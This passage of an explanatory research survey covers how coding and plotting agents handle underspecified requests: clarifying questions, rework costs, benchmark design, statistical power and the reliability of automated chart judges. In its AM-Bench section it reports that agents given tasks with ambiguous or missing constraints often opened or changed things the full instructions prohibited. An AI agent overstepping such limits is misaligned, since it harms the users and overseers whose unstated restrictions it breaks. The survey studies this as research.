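- Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the short reports when the prompt merely allowed questions. When the prompt described questions as critical to success, it missed 18% and asked unnecessarily about only 3% of the full reports.
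- Qwen 3 Coder never asked anything, whatever the prompt.
- Llama 3.1, with moderate encouragement, asked about 91% of the short reports and 95% of the full ones.
- DeepSeek-v2 became less likely to ask as the encouragement grew stronger.

So the same instruction to "ask if anything is unclear" will work quite differently from one model to another. These models are older than those in SWE-Clar, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current models.

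When Claude Sonnet 4 had to ask, it searched the code first and asked only for what it couldn't find there. It averaged 4.0 questions per report, while Qwen 3 Coder averaged 6.0 and obtained about the same amount of information.

The number of turns matters because each one takes up the user's time. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured how many turns models took to recover missing details from a scripted user whose replies were sometimes incomplete. GPT5-Coder took 1.5 turns on average and Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4. Across the 11 agents tested, the quality of the opening questions correlated only weakly with performance over a whole conversation (0.32). Someone who tests only a model's first reply could therefore choose the wrong model for a longer exchange.

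### Training a model to ask useful questions

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found that agents' success levelled off as they asked more questions, while the share of those questions that a user could answer fell. They trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions on behalf of a separate coding agent.

Researchers removed different kinds of detail from bug reports to find out which matter most. Across 700 altered reports, the coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among several factors, to estimate how much each kind of detail contributed. Error messages and other descriptions of the failure contributed most, followed by details of how to implement the fix. The margins of error overlap, so this ranking is tentative.

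CLARITI started from the open model Qwen3 8B. It first learned from 3,000 example sets of questions and then practised on 1,000 other reports with reinforcement learning. The reward is the average of four scores for each set of questions:

- *Non-redundancy* is the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer.
- *Diversity* is the share that don't resemble one another or stock questions used for other reports.
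- *Answerability* is the share whose answers appear in the complete report.
- *Relevance* is the average importance of the information requested.

The scoring runs in that order, and a set of questions that fails one stage gets no reward and skips the rest. The order prevents a set from earning a reward with questions that are answerable but useless, such as "What exit code does the build return?" when the report already states that the build fails with exit code 1. The reward doesn't include whether the agent fixes the bug, because running the agent for every set of questions would take too much computing power.

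The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 incomplete reports, with GPT-5 as the simulated user.

| Source of questions | Bugs fixed (%) | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| Complete report, no questions | 41.6 | 0 |

CLARITI fixed only three more bugs than GPT-5, so its main advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions. It made up three-quarters of the drop in success caused by missing information. About 26% of its questions were about the error itself, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. For a report of stray spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, while GPT-5 asked about spacing in the intermediate typesetting file, which few users would know.

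Training without the answerability score lowered success to 24.4%, and training without the relevance score lowered it to 32.0%. The researchers infer that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its context. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 nano's questions were almost exactly as answerable as those from the version trained without the answerability score (0.339 and 0.341), yet they led to 29.6% success. Even with full training, only 37% of CLARITI's questions had answers that were in the complete report but missing from the incomplete one.

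### Talking through a chart

İnan and colleagues tested whether a program can detect ambiguous requests for plotting code and whether a conversation improves the result. They used the 155 DS-1000 problems they had labelled by hand.

They measured detection with AUC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen problem with a given kind of ambiguity higher than one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their best method had a model rate each request from 1 to 10 using their taxonomy of ambiguities, and averaged 0.579. Checking which function calls and settings stayed the same across sampled programs scored 0.443, and having the model state its uncertainty about its own solution scored 0.424. For underspecification, the most common kind of ambiguity, the best method scored 0.530. None of these methods is accurate enough to decide when a plotting tool should ask a question.

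The conversations helped more. One model played the user and could see either the code or the picture of the intended chart. GPT-4o played the programmer, with a prompt based on one of three theories of dialogue. The *cooperative* prompt has GPT-4o reason about what the user has in mind, the *discoursive* prompt has it tie each remark to the conversation so far, and the *inquisitive* prompt has it look for a question implied by the user's request and answer it. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

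| Dialogue strategy | User sees the code | User sees the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 79.44 | 75.23 |
| Discoursive | 74.11 | 74.06 |
| Inquisitive | 66.34 | 64.56 |

The score was 68.38% without dialogue and 87.74% with requests rewritten to remove the ambiguity. The cooperative strategy closed 57% of this gap when the simulated user could see the code and 35% when it could see only the picture. The 35% figure is more realistic, because someone who had the code wouldn't need to request it.

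The inquisitive strategy's prompt told the programmer to answer implied questions, so its poor results don't show that asking questions is harmful. The programmer could also make statements instead of asking questions. In one example, it says it will use the default legend settings, and the user replies that the legend should go at the top left. For the sales chart, "I'll plot total revenue" gives a manager the same chance to object as "Total or average?", but the manager doesn't need to reply if the guess is right.

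### Asking first or asking along the way

An agent can ask its questions before it starts coding or as they come up. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on SWE-Clar. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49% of the projects when it asked everything first and 26% when it could alternate between questions and coding. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 39% and 13%. Both models also understood the requirements less well when they alternated.

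Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. Another possible explanation is that agents ask fewer questions once they start coding. Stronger models might cope better, since the two used here were the weakest, or tied for weakest, in the main test.

Data from real users also shows that agents redo more work when information arrives late. *Requirements After the First Edit* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026), as summarised in *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026), covers 3,553 coding-agent sessions from *SWE-chat*, a collection recorded by open-source developers. The researchers replayed each agent's edits to see what it had written when the user added a requirement. In the next five edits, the agent deleted or replaced an average of 57.5 lines of its own code, compared with 29.4 lines after similar points in the same session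 with no new requirement. About 74% of the discarded lines had survived at least three earlier edits.

The ratio between the two figures is 1.96, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.31 to 2.82. With stricter matching, the ratio falls to 1.66, and its interval, from 0.97 to 2.71, just includes 1, which would mean no effect. The count of discarded lines is also an upper limit, because reformatted or moved code can be counted as deleted.

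A controlled experiment on 25 tasks separated the effect of when a constraint is given from the effect of its difficulty. Two agents received a constraint either at the start or after a first round of coding. In the second round, they rewrote an average of 9.3 lines if the constraint was new and 0.1 if they had known it from the start. The final programs passed 92.9% of the tests when the constraint came late and 95.0% when it came at the start. Warning an agent that a constraint was coming made no clear difference.

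An agent can rewrite nine lines in seconds, so on small tasks like these, most of the rework effort R is the time a person spends noticing and explaining the problem. The experiment also supplied the constraint without anyone asking for it, so it shows the value of knowing a requirement early. The SWE-Clar results show how much of that value an agent can gain by asking questions itself.

### Objections to asking

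Questions interrupt people and often set them back by more than the minute it takes to reply. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight may come back to find a question and no program. An agent can reduce this disruption by searching the files first, grouping related questions and asking them before the user leaves. If the user has already gone and the work is easy to undo, the agent can continue with its best guess and state the assumption at the top of its report.

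Some users can't answer because they don't yet know what they want. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) reconstructed programming tasks from real sessions and found that 87.6% of them drew on something the user wrote after the opening message. It is unclear how much of this the agent could have learned earlier by asking. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, 82% of the late requirements with an identifiable trigger came from the user's preferences and 16% from seeing the agent's work. People often discover a preference only when they see something that violates it, so the 82% may include requirements that users could not have stated at the start, although *The 2× Rework Tax* infers from this figure that they nearly always could have.

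A rough draft is more useful than a question to a user who doesn't yet know what they want. A manager may not realize that she wants average sales until she sees a chart of totals in which the biggest region looks the best. But relying on later corrections has risks. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents implemented 77.3% of newly requested behaviours on the first attempt, and 11.4% of the requirements they had previously met failed at a later check.

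The most serious objection to the experiments is that simulated users answer too well. They have the complete requirements, don't tire of questions and reply immediately. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users may be more cooperative than real people. In SWE-Clar, the checking model sent back 561 of the simulated client's 4,418 replies for revision, and 46% of those went from wrong to right. Without this check, which real clients don't have, at least 6% of the answers would have misled the agent.

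Simulated users can also be less helpful than real ones. The client in SWE-Clar answers only what the agent asks, while a real client might volunteer other details. The user in Ambig-SWE replies "I don't have that information" if a detail isn't in the report, but a real bug reporter could often run the program again and find out. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more. The gains in SWE-Clar were 34 and 43 points, so asking would probably still help if real clients answered somewhat less reliably, but the size of the benefit for real users is unknown.

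## Testing whether one approach is more reliable than another

No experiment described so far compares all five responses on the same requests with the same model. VisPath's lead comes from plotting tasks, and the largest gains from asking come from freelance software projects, so we can't tell from those figures which approach works better. It is fairly easy to design a test that could settle this, but it would need more tasks than most chart studies have used.

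### A fair test, step by step

1. Collect real requests, and have each user write down which results they would accept before they see any. Then write a fuller version of each request that states those requirements. Orchid also pairs clear and ambiguous versions, but a model produced its ambiguous ones.
2. Give every method the same model, the same surrounding software and the same number of model calls. If one method makes eight calls, single-pass generation gets eight attempts and a rule for choosing among them.
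3. Run every method several times on both versions of every request.
4. Score each result twice, once against all the interpretations a reasonable user might accept and once against what this user wanted.

Comparing methods on clear versions of the requests shows whether one handles gaps better or just writes better code. Suppose method A satisfies 85% of the clear requests and 65% of the short, underspecified ones, while method B satisfies 75% and 55%. A leads by 10 points on both, so it has no special advantage with underspecified requests.

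The two scores in step 4 measure different things. A method that always plots average sales gets full marks on the first, since averages are a reasonable reading of "monthly sales", but fails on the second whenever a manager wanted totals. A method that asks questions gets information the others don't have, so the test results should also include how many questions each user had to answer.

### Four measures and what they miss

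The executable rate counts every program that runs, even if it draws nothing useful. Hostnik and Sokolov (2026) counted blank charts separately in *VegaChat*. On one set of realistic requests, 7.9% of the programs from CoML4VIS, the single-call method mentioned earlier, failed with an error, but 14.3% either failed or drew a blank chart. A chart can be blank because the program filters for "JP" in a column that contains "Japan".

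Scoring charts by how closely they match a single reference penalises those that are valid but different. The same set of requests pairs each reference chart with a command, a query and a question, and VegaChat scored lowest on the questions, which Hostnik and Sokolov suspect leave more room for interpretation. In one case, their rule-based comparison gave a score of 0.6% to a chart that conveyed the same information as the reference in a different form, while a vision-language model gave it 78%.

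Measuring coverage requires a list of valid interpretations, which Luo and colleagues provide in nvBench 2.0. But a method can raise its coverage by returning more charts, and coverage doesn't measure whether the user ends up with the right one.

Consistency across runs requires some care, because a method can be consistently wrong. A useful version counts only successes. If s out of n runs succeed, and we pick k of those runs at random, then

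chance that all k succeed = C(s, k) / C(n, k)

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The two systems in the earlier example from Huang and colleagues have the same mean success but differ on these measures. The one that succeeds once in three runs on every task scores 100% for succeeding at least once and 0% for succeeding every time. The one that succeeds in all three runs on a third of the tasks scores 33.3% on both. Someone who checks each chart and can try again would prefer the first system. The second is better for a report that runs unattended every month, provided that its task is one of those the system can do.

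### AM-Bench

Huang and colleagues' AM-Bench applies much of this procedure to agents. It has 48 practical tasks, such as compiling a sales report, scheduling a meeting or setting permissions on a directory. Each task has a full version and six underspecified ones, in which the goal, the context or a constraint is ambiguous or missing. Context means the inputs and tools the agent should use, and constraints are mostly limits on what it may open or change.

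The researchers tested five models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. Each model ran in Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw, which are *harnesses*, the software that manages a model's context and tools. Each combination of model and harness ran three times on each version of each task, with a limit of five minutes per run.

A run *completes* a task if it produces the required result and takes the required steps. It *complies* if it breaks none of the intended constraints, including any the agent never saw. Success requires both. The table gives percentages of runs, averaged over the 20 combinations of model and harness.

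| Version | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked a question | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 36.8 |
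| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

Unclear goals mostly stopped agents from finishing. Unclear context also stopped them from finishing, and it raised token use to about 181,000 per run, compared with 107,000 with the full instructions. Unclear constraints hardly affected completion, but agents often did things the full instructions prohibited.

The 0% in the last row is partly due to how the researchers wrote the tasks. In the full version of the scheduling task, the instructions forbid opening protected profiles and validation packets. The version with the missing constraint drops the ban and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent can fail for following this instruction. The ambiguous file task asks for a suitable summary but accepts only the line count. AM-Bench therefore measures how often agents match a hidden intention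 and gives no credit for other reasonable interpretations.

Its most useful result for comparing methods is that the rankings changed when information was missing. The last three columns of this table show averages over the six underspecified versions.

| Model | Success, full version (%) | Mean success (%) | At least one of three runs (%) | All three runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9 | 17.0 | 23.9 | 10.3 |
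| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5 | 13.6 | 21.0 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.9 | 24.8 | 39.9 | 11.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9 | 23.7 | 36.1 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5 | 19.5 | 32.4 | 8.5 |

The two GPT models led on the full versions and came last on the underspecified ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest mean success, but GLM-5.3 was slightly more likely to succeed all three times. Some of the differences reflect speed more than interpretation, since V4 Pro ran out of time in 17.5% of its underspecified runs and V4 Flash in 0.3%.

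Switching the harness from OpenClaw to NullClaw also changed the results, raising V4 Pro's mean success by 8.6 points and lowering GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. A study that changes both the method and the harness therefore can't show that the method caused the difference.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which the agent asked a question and replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of the task. By this estimate, answers would raise the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing. They would help little when constraints were missing, because agents seldom asked about them. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state constraints first.

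The estimate is generous because it assumes that one question recovers all the missing information and ignores any rule the agent broke before asking. It also depends heavily on the harness. Agents asked questions in 26.6% of the underspecified runs with NullClaw and in 8.5–10.7% with the other harnesses. With answers, estimated success rises from 19.9% to 36.0% for NullClaw and from 22.2% to 29.6% for Codex, which puts NullClaw ahead.

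### How many tasks a comparison needs

A success rate is an estimate, because a different set of tasks would give a different figure. If a method succeeds on a share p of n tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 60% on 100 tasks,

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 50% to 70%.

Seo and colleagues report executable rates of 60% for VisPath and 58% for MatPlotAgent on 100 tasks, with both systems using GPT-4o mini. If the two systems had run on separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 7.0 points, more than three times the 2-point gap.

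*Power* is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

tasks. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For 58% against 60%, this is 7.84 × 0.4836 / 0.0004, or about 9,500 tasks per method. For 50% against 60%, it is about 380. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tasks.

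Running both methods on the same tasks and comparing them task by task can reduce these numbers a lot. Tasks that both methods pass, or both fail, don't favour either one. Let b be the share of tasks that only the first method passes and c the share that only the second passes. The number of tasks needed is then

n = 7.84 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

| Gap | Separate tasks, per method | Same tasks | Assumed disagreement |
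|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points (60% and 58%) | 9,500 | 1,950 | 6% and 4% of tasks |
| 10 points (60% and 50%) | 380 | 150 | 15% and 5% of tasks |

The saving depends on how often the methods disagree. If their results on a task were unrelated, methods with success rates of 60% and 58% would disagree on about 48% of tasks, and the formula would again give 9,500 tasks. Two plotting systems built on the same model probably disagree much less often.

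VisPath and MatPlotAgent attempted the same 100 tasks. Suppose that, on each of ten tasks, only one of the two systems produced a program that ran. To produce the 2-point gap, one system would have succeeded on six of those ten and the other on four. Ten tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 75% of the time.

McNemar's test does this calculation for any number of disagreements. The usual formula is (|B − C| − 1)² / (B + C), where B is the number of tasks that only the first method passes and C is the number that only the second passes. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. *VisPuzzle* (2026) uses the test to compare two ways of judging composite charts. Its own scoring function agreed with people 80.0% of the time, compared with 60.0% for GPT-5.2, and the test value was 6.05. Those figures are consistent with 60 judgments, including 16 that only the scoring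 function got right and 4 that only GPT-5.2 got right, since 11²/20 = 6.05. A 20-point gap can therefore be significant even in a sample this small.

The same reasoning applies to the AM-Bench results, with each task's average as one comparison. Codex beat OpenClaw by 1.5 points in mean success but did better on 24 tasks and worse on 19, which could easily be chance. DeepSeek V4 Flash beat V4 Pro on 34 of the 48 tasks, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

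Repeating runs on the same tasks can reduce the standard error less than adding new tasks would. If a system has a one-in-three chance of success on every task, running it three times on each of 100 tasks cuts the standard error from 4.7 percentage points to 2.7. If it always succeeds on a third of the tasks and always fails on the rest, the standard error stays at 4.7. Treating the 300 runs as 300 separate tasks would give 2.7 in both cases, which is too low in the second.

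### What can bias the scores

All these calculations assume that the scores are correct. Suppose an automatic judge gives the wrong verdict on a share e of good charts and the same share of bad ones. The measured gap between two methods is then (1 − 2e) times the real one. A judge that is wrong 6% of the time shrinks a 10-point gap to 8.8 points. One that is wrong 23% of the time shrinks it to 5.4 points, and the test needs more than three times as many tasks as it would with correct scores.

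Judging mistakes that affect one method more than the other are worse, because they can make equally reliable methods look different. Suppose two methods each draw the right chart 60% of the time, but the judge wrongly passes 10% of the first method's bad charts and 5% of the second's. The first method will appear 2 points better, and testing on more tasks won't correct this.

This could happen when the judge and the system share a model, as in some of the VisPath runs. If the model misses a fault both when it gives feedback and when it scores the chart, the fault stays in the chart and doesn't lower the score. Using a judge from another developer reduces this risk, as does having people check a sample of charts from each method.

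Artificial ambiguity is also a problem for the answer key. To find columns that a user might confuse, Luo and colleagues expanded abbreviated column names, looked for related meanings in ConceptNet, a public database of word associations, and had GPT-4o-mini choose the final pairs. One pair was `ctry_code` and `city_code`, but few people who ask for a country code would accept a city code. In AM-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the underspecified versions and was also one of the models tested, although the researchers reviewed its drafts.

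Ai, Miao and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach for scientific images in *SciVisAgentBench*. When a task allowed substantially different but equally reasonable results, they either added detail or excluded the task. This makes scoring easier, but it means the benchmark can't show how well a system handles an underspecified request.

### How well chart judges agree with people

A model judge agrees with people most when it answers specific questions. In *DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a small vision-language model from the Qwen family answered yes-or-no questions about each chart, such as whether one bar should be taller than another. Of its 2,339 answers about 180 charts, 94.1% matched people's answers, with a kappa of 0.852, where 1 is perfect agreement.

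That result doesn't carry over to other judges. GPT-5.2 gave the same answers as the Qwen model only 77.3% of the time. If the Qwen model was wrong on 5.9% of the questions, GPT-5.2 matched people on at most about 83%. A researcher who changes the judge therefore needs to check the new one against people.

Automatic scores agree less with people's ratings when the question is broader. Hostnik and Sokolov had ten people rate 171 charts and compared their ratings with several automatic scores. A reference-based score in the style of MatPlotBench had a correlation of 0.73 with people's ratings, compared with 0.46 for a score that used no reference. The comparison favours the reference-based score because people were also rating how well each chart matched the reference.

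For overall quality, agreement was lower still. *VisJudge-Bench* collected expert-checked ratings of 3,090 visualizations and, on its test set, found correlations with human ratings of 0.428 for GPT-5 and 0.482 for GPT-4o. Most models also scored too high. People gave an average of 3.13 out of 5, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 3.87. Raising every method's scores equally wouldn't affect a comparison, but several models also gave nearly every chart about a 4, which makes good and bad charts hard to tell apart.

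A judge may also be less reliable for one system than for another. In *ChartNet* (2026), GPT-4o graded tables that models had extracted from charts. Its grades correlated with a person's at 0.86 for a strong model and 0.62 for a weak one. Part of that difference may be statistical, since correlations tend to fall when scores vary less.

Adding more model judges doesn't solve the problem, because models can agree with one another and still be wrong. Ai and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.669 among 12 experts and 0.817 among 15 sets of scores from three models. Some of the extra agreement is unsurprising, since several sets came from the same model.

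A judge that always agrees with people can still miss wrong numbers if both look only at the picture. When asked to draw charts from long business reports, Gemini 3 Pro produced a chart 98% of the time and passed 74% of the visual checks, but it scored only 0.45 out of 1 for calculating the right values. Tang and colleagues calculated this score by having the model save its numbers and comparing them with the correct ones. The same check would show whether a sales chart uses totals or averages.
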